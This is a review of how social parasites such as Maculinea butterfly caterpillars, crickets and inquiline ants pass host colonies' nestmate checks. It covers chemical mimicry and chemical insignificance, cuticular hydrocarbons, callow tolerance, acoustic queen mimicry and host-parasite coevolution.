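# Chemical mimicry and chemical insignificance in social parasites of insect colonies

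## How a colony recognises its members, and the ways of passing as one

Parasites that live inside colonies of ants, wasps and bees can exploit the stored food, the guarded nest, the brood, and the workers, which feed and clean anything they take for a nestmate. Workers check the insects they meet largely by smell. An ant touches a newcomer with its antennae, detects the thin coat of wax on its body, and within moments either carries on or attacks. A parasite can pass this check by carrying the same compounds as its hosts in roughly the same proportions, which is called chemical mimicry. It can also pass by carrying so little of the compounds its hosts respond to that they do not detect it as foreign, which is called chemical insignificance.

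The inspection is accurate. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes a test with workers from small colonies of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*. They attacked nestmates in none of 15 trials, workers from other small colonies in all 15, and workers from large foreign colonies in 14 of 15.

### The wax on an insect's body

The most important compounds in this coat are cuticular hydrocarbons, which are chain molecules made only of carbon and hydrogen. A linear alkane is a straight chain with only single bonds. A methyl-branched alkane has one or more single-carbon side groups, and an alkene has a double bond in the chain. The chains are usually 20 to 40 carbons long, according to Lorenzi and d'Ettorre (2020), in *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects*, though heavier compounds also occur. Many different compounds are possible because branches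 and double bonds can occur at many positions. A single ant carries dozens, according to Cohen, Inbar and Privman (2025), in *Genomic Architecture of Nestmate Recognition Cues in the Desert Ant*. An individual's profile is the full set of these compounds it carries, with their amounts and proportions.

Insects probably used their cuticular wax to retain water long before any of them used it to tell nestmates from strangers. Linear alkanes retain water best because they stay solid below about 40°C and let little through; branched alkanes and alkenes lower the melting point of the blend and make it more permeable. But branched alkanes and alkenes seem to matter more than linear alkanes when workers recognise nestmates, so there is some tension between waterproofing and recognition. It is hard to say how much, since the quantity of wax is a poor guide to water loss. Lorenzi and d'Ettorre cite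 desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis*, which carry about a quarter as much hydrocarbon as *Myrmica* ants from damp northern forests and still lose less water.

Each species has its own set of cuticular hydrocarbons. *Genetic Basis of Cuticular Hydrocarbon Variation in the Desert Ant Cataglyphis niger* (Inbar, Saied and colleagues, 2026) describes how insects make them, a process biologists know mainly from fruit flies. Specialised cells build fatty acids of up to 18 carbons. One group of enzymes then lengthens the chain, another inserts double bonds, and a last group converts the fatty acid into a hydrocarbon, which travels through the blood to the cuticle. A species' enzymes, and how it regulates them, limit which hydrocarbons can appear on its surface. *Chemical profile of ants adapts rapidly*, from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, reports that ants' profiles evolve quickly in response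 to external selection pressures.

Colonies of the same species, by contrast, have the same compounds in different amounts. One colony may have slightly more of a particular alkene and slightly less of a particular alkane than a colony a hundred metres away. Guillem, Drijfhout and Martin (2014), in *Chemical deception among ant social parasites*, point out that a parasite must therefore match both the profile that marks the host species and the subtler variation that marks the particular colony.

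Much of the evidence that workers use these compounds to recognise nestmates is correlational, or comes from washing the wax off one ant and putting it on another. The cleanest test used the common Japanese ant *Formica japonica*, whose profile consists of only ten hydrocarbons: five linear alkanes with odd numbers of carbons from 25 to 33, and five alkenes of matching length. It has no branched alkanes, which are hard to obtain pure, so Akino's team could buy or synthesise every component and mix them in a given colony's proportions (Akino 2008, *Chemical strategies to deal with ants*). Workers from other colonies attacked the artificial blend, but workers from the colony it copied did not. No workers attacked blends of the alkanes alone or the alkenes alone.

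Ten compounds were enough in that ant, and workers needed both classes. In *Formica exsecta*, a European relative, *The Scent of Ant Brood* notes that only one series of alkenes makes adult workers attack strangers. Alkenes also appear to matter most in honey bees, since bees learn and distinguish them better than alkanes, according to *The Pheromone Landscape of Apis mellifera*. The recognition cues are the compounds that workers of a given species actually use, which may be a small part of the profile. This matters for any claim of mimicry because a parasite can closely resemble its host over the whole profile but differ in those few compounds, or match it in those few and have a quite different profile overall.

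### How a colony comes to share an odour

Each worker makes its own hydrocarbons. Some cover its cuticle, and some go into the postpharyngeal gland, a reservoir in the head that opens into the throat. The worker passes them on from there. Ants mix their hydrocarbons by feeding one another mouth to mouth, licking one another clean and brushing against the same nest walls, until they all carry much the same blend, the colony odour. Biologists call this the Gestalt model. *Chemical Ecology and Social Parasitism in Ants* (Lenoir, D'Ettorre and colleagues, 2001) cites experiments with radioactive compounds in *Cataglyphis niger*, a desert ant, which confirmed that individuals come to share an odour in this way. Cohen and colleagues describe a simpler demonstration in a related species, *C. iberica*. When researchers divided colonies into two groups, the groups' hydrocarbon profiles drifted apart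 and the ants began to fight. After the researchers reunited them, the profiles converged again.

Some social insects don't fit this model well. The ant *Pachycondyla apicalis* does not feed mouth to mouth and grooms little, and its workers transfer hydrocarbons only weakly. Honey bees fit even less well. In *The cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of honey bee workers*, Vernier, Krupp and colleagues (2019) followed sister bees of known age and found that their profiles changed in a regular sequence as they grew older. To separate the effects of age and task, the researchers also set up colonies of only day-old bees, in which some workers start foraging at about a week old. In these colonies, profiles varied with task. Only foragers were rejected at the entrance of a strange hive. The researchers conclude that a bee's profile develops mainly from within, under the influence of the colony around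 it, and not through exchange. Profiles also vary within ant colonies. *Worker Personality and Its Association with Spatially Structured Division of Labor* found that they differed with a worker's place in the nest, and that workers outside had the highest share of linear alkanes. Workers must therefore tolerate some variation, or they would attack their own colony's foragers.

Two recent studies of *C. niger* examined how far genes determine the amounts of hydrocarbons. Cohen and colleagues sampled colonies along four kilometres of beach in northern Israel and obtained usable data from 244 workers in 45 colonies. They searched the genome for locations where variation was associated with the relative amounts of 34 hydrocarbons, both for individual ants and for colony averages. They report 99 candidate locations for 18 of the hydrocarbons, but note that they chose a lenient cut-off, at which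 about three in ten candidates should be false. At the customary 5 per cent false-discovery rate, only seven remain. The negative result may be more informative, since the largest axis of variation in the profiles had no genetic association, and most associations for combined traits involved two axes that together account for less than 13 per cent of the variance. Cohen and colleagues attribute the main differences to the environment.

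To limit differences in environment, Inbar and colleagues studied 81 brothers from a single nest, which had eaten the same food and lived in the same surroundings. They found 19 locations in the genome that influenced 8 of 31 hydrocarbons. Each location accounted for between 13 and 25 per cent of the variation in its compound, and three together accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in one linear alkane. For most compounds, though, environment seemed to matter more than genes. With so few males, the study would have missed small genetic effects. Male profiles are used in courtship, not in guarding a nest, so applying the results to workers is an assumption, though a reasonable one because the same enzymes probably make the same compounds in both.

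If this holds beyond one desert ant species, a parasite's genes can supply the compounds typical of a host species but can hardly supply the proportions of the particular colony it will enter, which depend on what that colony has eaten and where it lives. To match those proportions, the parasite must change its profile after it arrives, and the hosts are the obvious source of the compounds it needs.

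Each worker carries a template, an internal representation of the odour a nestmate should have, and compares it with the odour of each insect it meets. Ants learn this template, mostly soon after they emerge as adults. When researchers rear young *Formica selysi* and *Manica rubida* ants in one nest, the two species exchange hydrocarbons and live together without fighting. *Changes in the Hydrocarbon Proportions of Colony Odor* reports evidence of learning in paper wasps. *Polistes dominula* workers attacked strangers of another species, *P. nimphus*, about 30 times on average, but their sisters from nests that *P. nimphus* females had usurped attacked them only about 10 times. The two groups attacked strangers of their own species about as often as each other, averaging 25 and 21 attacks, so the usurped workers had learned a different odour rather than become less aggressive in general.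 Young workers can thus learn to accept a parasite that is in the nest when they emerge.

### Callows

A newly emerged adult, or callow, carries very little colony odour and little wax of any kind. Lenoir and colleagues give figures for several ants. Five hours after emergence, *Manica rubida* and *Formica selysi* workers carried 0.15 and 0.12 micrograms of hydrocarbon per milligram of body weight. Two days later they had 0.3 and 0.22, and at a month both species levelled off at 0.6. In *Cataglyphis niger* the postpharyngeal gland held 1.2 micrograms at emergence, 4 after a day, 15.8 after a week and up to 28 in mature ants. In *C. iberica* the amount in the gland rose roughly twentyfold, from under 0.1 micrograms.

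The time a callow needs to reach an adult profile varies between species. Lorenzi and d'Ettorre give about 20 days for the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*, four for the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* and three for *Polistes* wasps. In the wasps, the composition of the hydrocarbons changes along with their amount, and the proportions of branched alkanes and longer chains increase. Insects stop making hydrocarbons around the time of a moult and resume soon afterwards, so the low starting point seems to result from how insects grow rather than from anything specific to social life.

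During that short period, other colonies will usually accept a young worker. Experimenters have moved callows of ants, wasps and bees into strange colonies, sometimes of another species, without provoking the residents. A week-old worker is less likely to be accepted. The usual explanation, which honey bee researchers call the blank slate hypothesis, is that a callow has too few cues for residents to recognise it as foreign. Another explanation fits the same facts. Callows emerge in every colony all summer, so older workers might learn that an insect with almost no cues is one of theirs.

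Rueppell, De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Testing learning as alternative to the blank slate hypothesis*, tested whether honey bees learn to tolerate callows. They split three colonies in half and, from one half of each, removed all brood that was about to emerge. Marked bees then grew up for three weeks with or without callows around them. The researchers put these bees in dishes in groups of nine, added a callow from an unrelated colony and scored their behaviour for eight minutes. If tolerance is learned, the bees without experience of callows should have been more hostile. Biting or stinging occurred in 10 of 40 dishes of inexperienced bees and in 5 of 34 dishes of experienced bees, which was not a significant difference. However, the difference is in the direction the learning hypothesis predicts, and the inexperienced bees could have learned what a callow smells like during their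 own emergence. Rueppell and colleagues say that the decisive test is still missing.

"Blank" may also be too strong a word for bees. The mean amounts that Vernier and colleagues list for individual hydrocarbons add up to about 29 micrograms in day-old bees and 34 in foragers in one colony, and 41 and 65 in a second. The composition changed more than the total. One compound with two double bonds rose more than fivefold in both colonies, while two groups of branched alkanes fell by more than half. Perhaps bees from other colonies leave a callow alone because it lacks particular cues rather than hydrocarbons in general.

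Older ants can evidently tell a callow from an old worker, even when they can't tell which colony it comes from. Older ants of *C. iberica* carry callows between the nests of a colony, and *Camponotus vagus* workers bring callows back into the nest when an experimenter leaves them outside. An attractive secretion may also be involved, but Lenoir and colleagues found no chemical data to settle the question.

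Workers may extend the same tolerance to an adult parasite that is as bare as a callow. A bare surface also takes up the colony's hydrocarbons readily, which is how the callow itself becomes a full member, so the parasite need not stay bare for long. It is hard to see how a colony could prevent this, because workers that attacked anything with few cues would also attack their own young sisters.

### Who the parasites are

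In the narrow sense, a social parasite is a social insect that lives off the labour of another social species. Lenoir and colleagues counted some 220 such species among ants in 2001, out of more than 10,000 known ant species. In temporary social parasites, a young queen enters a host colony, gets rid of the host queen and has the host workers raise her brood, until her own workers replace them. A slave-making ant colony starts the same way but never becomes independent. Its workers raid other nests for brood, and the ants that emerge do the colony's work. An inquiline lives permanently in the host's nest and does not raid. In the extreme form, it leaves the host queen alive to keep producing workers, and itself produces only males and new queens.

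Many animals that are not social insects also get into nests. Beetles, crickets, silverfish, spiders and the caterpillars of some butterflies live in ant colonies, where they eat the brood or stored food, or get the ants to feed them. Specialists call them myrmecophiles ("ant-lovers"). They face the same inspection as a parasitic queen, and from here on the term "social parasite" includes them.

In the tropical ant *Ectatomma ruidum*, some workers steal food from neighbouring colonies of their own species. These thieves carry reduced quantities of cuticular compounds. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that residents may mistake them for nestmates because they smell faint, like callows (newly emerged workers).

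### Names for the disguises

The terms for these disguises can mean different things in different papers. The older convention classifies disguises by where the compounds come from. Akino reserves "chemical mimicry" for a parasite that synthesises the host's hydrocarbons, and uses "chemical camouflage" for one that takes them from the host. *Cuticular Lipids as a Cross-Talk among Ants, Plants and Butterflies* makes the same distinction.

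Akino gives examples of parasites that acquire their host's chemical profile through bodily contact. A small cricket of the genus *Myrmecophilus* lives with several ant species and carries the profile of whichever it is living with. If it is moved to a new colony, the ants attack. The cricket dodges, keeps coming back to touch them, and within about a week has the new colony's profile, even when the new hosts are another species. Without bodily contact, it loses most of its ant-like hydrocarbons. The parasitic wasp *Paralipsis eikoae* climbs onto the back of a *Lasius* ant and rubs the ant's abdomen with its middle legs, after which the wasp's profile resembles the ant's.

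For many parasites, though, nobody knows where the hydrocarbons come from. Chemical analysis can show that a parasite's hydrocarbons match its host's, but not whether the parasite made them or picked them up, and some species do both. To find out, a researcher can inject a radioactive precursor into the parasite and check whether labelled hydrocarbons appear on its surface. This is delicate work because the parasite is often much smaller than an ant.

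"Camouflage" had meanwhile acquired a second meaning. von Beeren, Pohl and Witte (2012), in *On the Use of Adaptive Resemblance Terms in Chemical Ecology*, compared the usage of twelve reviews. Some authors meant by camouflage that the compounds came from the host. Others meant that the animal resembled something of no interest to the host, or blended into the background. Von Beeren and colleagues proposed to drop the word and to classify by what the host perceives:

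- In chemical crypsis, the host doesn't pick the animal out from the background at all.
- In chemical masquerade, the host notices a separate object but takes it for something uninteresting.
- In chemical mimicry, the host takes the animal for something that interests it, such as a nestmate or a larva.
- In chemical hiding, the animal has no relevant cues, or has them in amounts too small for the host to perceive, so that there is no resemblance to speak of.

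"Innate" or "acquired" can then be added before the term to show where the parasite's cues come from. Von Beeren and colleagues think the source matters. When a parasite takes its cues from the host, selection on the host favours ways of preventing this, whereas a parasite that makes its own cues selects for hosts that are better at smelling small differences.

The scheme usefully predicts that a cryptic animal will lose its protection against a new background, while a masquerading one will keep it. Von Beeren and colleagues point to the twig-like caterpillar *Biston robustum*, whose surface chemicals resemble those of its food plant's twigs. It appears to be cryptic, because ants walk over it without reacting while it sits on that plant but attack it when it is moved to another kind of plant.

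The scheme met resistance over chemical insignificance. Lenoir, Fresneau, Errard and Hefetz introduced the term in a 1999 book chapter to describe the state of callows, and Lenoir and colleagues developed it in 2001 for parasites that are nearly odourless when they invade. Von Beeren and colleagues found it ambiguous, because some authors used it for animals without detectable cues and others for animals with weak but detectable ones. If a parasite has the faint profile of a callow, and workers perceive that profile and treat the parasite as a callow, this counts as mimicry under their scheme, because callows are of interest to ants. The example is plausible, since ants do fetch and carry their callows.

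Lorenzi and d'Ettorre replied that the term "chemical insignificance" should be kept and broadened. They apply it to a total absence of cuticular hydrocarbons, an amount below what the host can detect, and a profile of hydrocarbons that the host doesn't use as recognition cues. Some researchers had called this last condition "chemical transparency", a name that came from work on a parasitic hornet. They argue that all three conditions have the same effect on the host, because each leaves it without a cue to act on. They add that hiding and resembling can overlap, as "one can hide by resembling something else", and that the term was by then too well established to replace.

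Von Beeren and colleagues are right that an unnoticed parasite differs from one that hosts notice and ignore, and the broad sense of "insignificance" covers both. But applying their categories requires knowing what an ant perceives, and data on detection thresholds in social insects are very scarce. Researchers can use the broad term if they measure how much of each compound a parasite carries and record whether hosts attack it, though some cases may turn out to be mimicry of callows.

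From here on, chemical mimicry means carrying a profile that resembles the host's. It is synthesised mimicry if the parasite makes the compounds and acquired mimicry if it takes them from the host or the nest. Chemical insignificance has Lorenzi and d'Ettorre's broad sense.

| Condition of the parasite | Akino | von Beeren and colleagues | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes host-like compounds itself | chemical mimicry | innate chemical mimicry | synthesised mimicry |
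| Takes host-like compounds from host or nest | chemical camouflage | acquired chemical mimicry | acquired mimicry |
| Has no cues, or too little for the host to detect | no separate term | chemical hiding | chemical insignificance |
| Has only compounds that the host does not use in recognition | no separate term | depends on what the host perceives | chemical insignificance |

Whether a disguise works depends on how workers decide whom to accept. No two nestmates are identical, so a worker must tolerate some departure from its template. The largest departure it tolerates is its acceptance threshold. *Ant responses in a lycaenid–ant symbiosis* remarks that a guest may not need a complete match and that it is unclear how much difference the ants will accept. The kind of departure also matters. Under the undesirable-present rule, a worker rejects an individual carrying a cue that is absent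 from its template or exceeds the amount in it. Under the desirable-absent rule, a worker rejects an individual that lacks a cue the template includes. A perfect mimic would pass under either rule, but an insect with no cues passes only if its hosts don't apply the desirable-absent rule.

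## Large blue butterflies: caterpillars that make the smell of ant brood

The caterpillars of large blue butterflies carry ant-like hydrocarbons before they meet an ant. Large blues live in Europe and Asia. Most research uses the genus name *Maculinea*, though many recent papers use *Phengaris*. A caterpillar spends its first weeks on a plant and then drops to the ground, where a red ant of the genus *Myrmica* carries it into the nest. The caterpillar lives there for most of a year or longer, and either the workers feed it or it eats ant larvae.

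### From the food plant to the nest

Most of the chemical work concerns the mountain Alcon blue, *M. rebeli*. Adults fly from late June to mid-July, and females lay their eggs on cross gentian, according to *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants*. The eggs hatch after about four days. The caterpillar feeds on the plant for 10 to 14 days, moults for the third time and drops off. Thomas, Elmes and colleagues (2013), in *Mimetic host shifts in an endangered social parasite of ants*, report that the caterpillar gains more than 98 per cent of its final body mass in the ant nest, where it stays for 11 to 23 months.

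The five European species differ in how they feed. According to *The Microbiome of the Maculinea-Myrmica Host-Parasite Interaction*, *M. arion* and *M. teleius* are predators that eat the ants' brood, *M. alcon* and *M. rebeli* are "cuckoos" that the workers feed directly, and *M. nausithous* feeds in both ways. Cuckoos stay in the brood chambers, where nurse ants give them regurgitated food, prey and unfertilised eggs. Predators can spend much of their time away from the brood and return to it to eat. The cuckoos' disguise therefore has to withstand much more contact with workers. Cuckoos probably evolved from predatory ancestors.

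Tartally, Koschuh and Varga (2014), in *The re-discovered Maculinea rebeli (Hirschke, 1904)*, point out that the original *M. rebeli* comes from above the conifer zone in the Austrian Alps. The lowland butterflies that most researchers have called *M. rebeli* may be a dry-grassland form of *M. alcon*. This section follows the older usage, in which *M. rebeli* means dry-grassland populations on cross gentian and *M. alcon* means wet-ground populations on marsh gentian.

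### Carried home by the first ant

Female butterflies do little to lay their eggs near a suitable nest. In the Spanish Pyrenees, Thomas and colleagues found eggs on gentians in the territories of four *Myrmica* species, with no sign that the females preferred any of them. When a caterpillar drops from the plant, the first *Myrmica* worker to find it takes it home, whatever the ant's species.

Akino, Knapp and colleagues (1999), in *Chemical mimicry and host specificity in the butterfly Maculinea rebeli*, provided the first direct evidence that this behaviour has a chemical basis. Caterpillars that had just moulted into their final stage and had never touched an ant already had hydrocarbons resembling those of *Myrmica schencki*, the usual host in south-western Europe. The researchers then put the caterpillars' hydrocarbons on glass dummies. According to Akino's later review, *M. schencki*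 workers carried these dummies, just as they carried dummies treated with the hydrocarbons of their own species. Since glass does not move, beg or make sounds, the compounds must be enough to make a worker pick it up. For many other parasites, the only evidence is that their hydrocarbon profile resembles the host's.

At this stage the caterpillar can't have taken the compounds from ants. It might have taken some from its food plant, since plants have waxes too, but later experiments on caterpillars kept without food make this unlikely as a general explanation.

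It is less clear that the caterpillar smells of *brood* in particular. *Myrmica* workers and larvae from the same colony do not differ significantly in their hydrocarbons, and Thomas and colleagues measured the mimicry by comparison with workers. An ant may be able to recognize from the hydrocarbons only that it has found something belonging to a *Myrmica* nest. A small object that smells of *Myrmica* and doesn't walk may be enough like a lost larva for a worker to carry it home. The results with glass dummies are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

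Matching one colony's chemical proportions seems to matter less for a mimic of larvae than for a mimic of adult workers. Wardlaw, Schonrogge and colleagues (2004) note in *Food stress causes differential survival of socially parasitic caterpillars of Maculinea rebeli* that *Myrmica* workers at first retrieve their own colony's larvae faster than larvae from another colony of the same species, but treat the two alike after a few days. A caterpillar that matches the species and survives those few days may therefore not need to match the colony closely.

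### What happens to the profile in the nest

After adoption, caterpillars carry a much fuller set of the host's hydrocarbons than they did on the plant. Akino and colleagues suggested that the caterpillars acquired the additional compounds by touching workers and brood. According to Akino's review, Karsten Schönrogge and co-workers showed in 2004 that caterpillars also make new host-like compounds once they are inside the nest.

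Schönrogge's team placed *M. rebeli* caterpillars for three weeks with colonies of their host ant, *M. schencki*, and of two non-hosts, *M. sabuleti* and *M. rubra*. The caterpillars reared by the non-hosts resembled the workers tending them more closely (78 and 73 per cent similarity) than those reared by *M. schencki* did (42 per cent). The researchers then kept the caterpillars away from ants for four days. Those from *M. schencki* nests did not change, while the similarity of the others to their former nurses fell to 52 and 56 per cent. Six compounds that could not have come from the two non-hosts appeared on the isolated caterpillars, and *M. schencki* carries five of them.

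In the nest of a non-host ant species, the caterpillar seems to suppress its own secretions and rely on hydrocarbons acquired from the ants. In its host's nest, it adds compounds of its own. Its overall chemical profile is less similar to the ants' there, yet it survives best in those nests in the wild. Overall similarity is evidently a poor guide to how well a disguise works, which would make sense if workers respond to only some of the compounds.

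Thomas and colleagues ran a stronger test with two populations that have different hosts. *M. rebeli* from Spain lives with *M. schencki*, while that from south-eastern Poland lives mainly with *M. sabuleti*. The two ants' profiles differ more than those of any other known pair of *Myrmica* species. The researchers collected colonies of both ants from the French Jura, where the butterfly doesn't occur, so that neither ant had any history with it, and gave each species both Spanish and Polish caterpillars. After six weeks, all four groups of caterpillars resembled the ants they lived with more closely than new caterpillars did.

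The researchers then kept some caterpillars alone for five days, unfed and in sterile conditions. Those that had lived with the wrong ant shifted chemically towards the ant their own population normally exploits. Spanish caterpillars from *M. sabuleti* nests lost a compound that *M. schencki* lacks and began to make two that are typical of it, heptacosane and 3-methyltricosane. Polish caterpillars from *M. schencki* nests lost two linear alkanes acquired there and gained another, docosane, which is characteristic of *M. sabuleti*. The caterpillars had no access to ants, food or plants, so they must have made the new compounds themselves. Two of the three had been absent before adoption, so the range of compounds a caterpillar makes grows after it enters the nest.

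Each group consisted of only three to five samples, and the chemical identifications were tentative, so the direction of the shift is more certain than the list of compounds. Among caterpillars reared with the hosts they are adapted to, isolation made no significant difference to the Spanish ones, but the Polish ones became less like *M. sabuleti*, which shows that they had acquired some of their resemblance from that host. *M. rebeli* thus uses both synthesised and acquired mimicry, in proportions that depend on the population and the nest.

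### Why caterpillars die in the wrong nest

Any *Myrmica* worker will pick up a caterpillar, so field counts can show what happens afterwards in each kind of nest. Thomas and colleagues followed three Spanish populations for five years and one Polish population for four. They used the distribution of eggs to estimate how many caterpillars each ant species adopted, after finding that survival on the plant did not depend on which species' territory the plant was in. They then searched the nests for pupae and emerging butterflies.

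In Spain, *M. schencki* adopted 24 per cent of the caterpillars, and all 148 survivors came from its nests. In Poland, the same ant adopted 28 per cent, but none of the 548 survivors came from its nests. Of the Polish adults, 77 per cent came from *M. sabuleti* nests and the rest from nests of *M. scabrinodis*, a close relative with a similar profile. The researchers also saw Polish *M. schencki* workers throw out mutilated caterpillars a few hours after foragers from the same colony had carried them in.

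Laboratory results had seemed to contradict this pattern for years. In well-fed captive colonies, caterpillars from the *M. schencki* populations grew up with almost any *Myrmica* species. In Wardlaw and colleagues' own earlier records of caterpillars that had already settled in, all 49 survived with *M. sabuleti*, all 37 with *M. scabrinodis* and 99 per cent of 147 with *M. schencki*. Some researchers therefore doubted that host specificity mattered much.

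Wardlaw and colleagues suspected that the food supply explained the difference. When a *Myrmica* colony starves, its workers eat the eggs and small larvae first, and the large larvae and pupae later. A caterpillar that the workers rank low should then die early. To test this, they set up 16 colonies of 50 workers, four from each of four species, using only colonies that had already shown they would accept caterpillars. They fed the colonies amply for about four weeks, then gave them less than the estimated survival requirement for another four. The reduced ration for each worker was equivalent to 0.07 of a fruit-fly larva a week and 0.07 milligrams of sugar.

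| Ant species | Caterpillars when starvation began | Alive four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| *M. schencki* (natural host) | 16 | 11 |
| *M. scabrinodis* | 14 | 6 |
| *M. rubra* | 13 | 1 |
| *M. sabuleti* | 9 | 1 |

The ants had chewed up most of the dead caterpillars, leaving bits of skin and hair on the rubbish heap, so these caterpillars had not simply starved. Three colonies of non-host species also held caterpillars with fresh wounds typical of ant bites. In 18 years of rearing *M. rebeli* in well-fed colonies, the researchers had never seen workers bite up a caterpillar that had settled in.

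The experiment supports their explanation only moderately. If there were no real difference in survival between caterpillars with *M. schencki* and those with the other three species combined, a difference this large would have a probability of 0.036, according to a test that allowed for caterpillars sharing a colony. All six survivors with *M. scabrinodis* came from two colonies, one of which lost none. Colonies that had accepted most of their young caterpillars at the start also tended to spare them under starvation. Once the researchers allowed for this, the species of ant explained none of the remaining variation. However, tolerance was correlated with species, and 16 colonies are too few to separate their effects. The *M. schencki* colonies also came from the butterfly's own region of France and the others from England, so local differences between colonies might have contributed.

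Hunger may also make the caterpillar easier to detect. Isolated, unfed caterpillars release more of their own secretions. If a hungry caterpillar does the same inside a nest, *M. schencki* workers will smell more of their own species' odour, but workers of another species will smell something foreign. Wardlaw and colleagues suggest that more vigorous begging could have a similar effect by drawing the workers' attention to an imperfect mimic.

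Thomas and colleagues measured a caterpillar's status in a colony by disturbing the nest and recording what the workers rescued first. Each test colony had 20 workers, five caterpillars and 15 young ants (pupae, large larvae and small larvae). Three hours after adoption, the workers left most of the caterpillars behind and took the others last. A week later, workers of the natural host rescued caterpillars as early as their own pupae and before their own larvae. In colonies of the wrong host, workers rescued only a fifth of the surviving caterpillars, and took these after the smallest ant larvae. There were only three to eight replicates of each combination, but when Spanish and Polish caterpillars were tested with the same two ant species, the results for one population were the reverse of those for the other. Neither a hardier caterpillar population nor a more tolerant ant species would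 produce that pattern.

### Sounding like a queen

It is odd that workers value a caterpillar above their own larvae if it merely smells like one of the colony. Schönrogge's team proposed that the additional compounds it makes in the nest may raise its standing. Sound may also contribute. *Myrmica* ants chirp by rubbing a scraper against a ridged plate near the front of the abdomen. *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics* describes such ant sounds as mostly short-range signals that ants use when recruiting foragers, mating, threatening and raising the alarm.

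The work on caterpillar sounds began with strange behaviour in captive colonies. *Caterpillars make noises like ants* describes how a team led by Francesca Barbero noticed an *M. schencki* queen treating an *M. rebeli* caterpillar as if it were a rival queen. The workers also treated it as more than a larva. In 2009 the team reported that *M. schencki* queens make sounds distinct from those of workers, and that the butterfly's caterpillars and pupae make sounds resembling the queen's. When the researchers played queen sounds to workers through a speaker, the workers behaved more protectively, and they responded similarly to the butterfly's sounds.

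Later recordings suggest that sound mimicry occurs in predatory species as well as cuckoos. The caterpillar of *M. arion* preys on brood and interacts less with workers, yet its sounds matched those of its host, *M. sabuleti*, at least as well as the sounds of the cuckoo *M. rebeli* matched those of *M. schencki*. Perhaps a predator also benefits when the workers that find it treat it as valuable.

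Large blues can be compared with the parasitic ant *Myrmica karavajevi*, a workerless inquiline. Casacci, Barbero and colleagues (2021), in *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*, found that its queens match the hydrocarbons of the queens of its host, *M. scabrinodis*. To test sound separately, they put ten host workers at a time in a small arena and played one of four recordings through a speaker beneath the soil: a host queen, a host worker, a parasite queen or white noise. Across 360 workers, the parasite queen's sounds attracted as much attention as the host queen's. The speaker had no ant hydrocarbons, so the workers were responding to sound alone. However, the parasite belongs to the same group of species as its host and may have inherited similar sounds and compounds from a common ancestor. A butterfly's resemblance to an ant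 queen is better evidence of adaptation because it can't have been inherited that way.

Hydrocarbons probably get the caterpillar picked up and accepted, and sound probably helps to raise its rank once it is among the brood. Rank matters when food is short or when workers have to move the brood in a hurry. But sound does not seem to make up for the wrong smell. Caterpillars in the wrong nests ranked at the bottom in the rescue tests, although they could presumably still make their usual sounds. Newly adopted caterpillars ranked low even in the right nests, which also suggests that queen-like sounds are not enough until the chemical profile has changed.

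Workers also don't treat the caterpillar exactly as they would treat a queen. If they did, starving *M. schencki* workers should have fed caterpillars at the expense of their own lives. Wardlaw and colleagues tested for this and found that these workers died no faster and lost no more weight than workers of the other species. They concluded that the caterpillar's status was still an open question. The sound experiments show that workers respond to the queen-like noise, but workers give up much less by attending to a speaker for a few minutes than by going hungry.

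### A butterfly that smells like a male ant

*Niphanda fusca* belongs to the same butterfly family as the large blues, and its caterpillars live in nests of the carpenter ant *Camponotus japonicus*, whose workers feed them. After adoption, a caterpillar's hydrocarbons resemble those of its host, particularly the males. Akino regards this as evidence that the caterpillar makes the compounds itself and adjusts them after it enters the nest, because a profile picked up by rubbing against the colony should resemble that of workers, with which males spend little time. Experiments with labelled precursors could confirm this. Workers also feed male ants, which do no work, so a male's odour could suit a caterpillar that lives in the same way.

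*M. rebeli* and the butterfly that parasitizes *Camponotus japonicus* seem to reach a privileged position in the colony by different means. The castes of *C. japonicus* differ enough in their hydrocarbons for a parasite to match one of them. In *Myrmica*, workers and larvae have much the same profile, so a parasite relies more on sound or a few additional compounds. *Host Ant Change of a Socially Parasitic Butterfly (Phengaris alcon)* notes that workers prefer *M. alcon* caterpillars even to the larvae that will become their own colony's new queens and males.

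### When hosts change their smell

When a parasite inherits its disguise, evolution in its host can make that disguise less effective. If the odour of a local ant population changes slightly, workers there can more easily tell the caterpillars from their own brood. Caterpillars whose compounds match the new odour will then survive better, and the butterfly population will evolve to match the ants until the ants change again. Different populations may be at different stages of this coevolutionary arms race, a pattern biologists call a geographic mosaic.

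Nash, Als and colleagues looked for such a mosaic in *M. alcon*, which uses two ants in Denmark, *Myrmica rubra* and *M. ruginodis* (*A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly*, 2008). They compared the surface chemistry of the caterpillars with that of both hosts in different places. The more closely the caterpillars matched a host, the more easily the butterfly exploited the ants' colonies. The geographic pattern suggested an arms race with *M. rubra* but not with *M. ruginodis*.

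The researchers attribute the difference to gene flow. *M. rubra* populations differ genetically, so a mutation that helps workers resist the butterfly can become common where the butterfly lives. National Geographic's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies* explains that *M. ruginodis* queens disperse more widely and often mate with males from places without the parasite. Genes from those populations dilute any local resistance. David Nash suspects that *M. ruginodis* serves as a back-up host that the butterfly can exploit when *M. rubra* has become too hard to deceive.

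He also found at least one place where *M. rubra* smelled very different and had no contact with the butterfly. He thought these ants had probably won their evolutionary arms race with the butterfly, which had then abandoned them. This would explain their unusual smell, since *M. rubra* colonies from northern Russia, Ukraine, Scotland and southern England have remarkably similar profiles. But the ants may already have smelled different for some other reason, such as chance or local conditions, in which case the butterfly might never have been able to establish itself there.

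A survey of present-day populations can't easily distinguish these histories, as Nash (2008) himself notes in a short review. Coevolution across a mosaic should produce traits that vary from place to place, some populations where parasite and host are badly matched, and few traits that coevolution has fixed throughout a species. Other processes can produce the same patterns. The firmer finding of the Danish work is the link between a close match and easy exploitation, which agrees with the behavioural experiments on *M. rebeli*. The arms race is a plausible account of how the pattern arose, and the difference in gene flow between the two ants supports it.

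### The price of an inherited disguise

Because the caterpillar makes its own host-like compounds, ants accept it at first contact. A small, soft caterpillar could hardly dodge attacks while it picked up the colony's odour, as the *Myrmecophilus* cricket does. It also could not groom an ant for hydrocarbons, as some other parasites do, before the ant decided how to treat it. Escaping notice would not help, because the caterpillar needs the ant to carry it to the nest.

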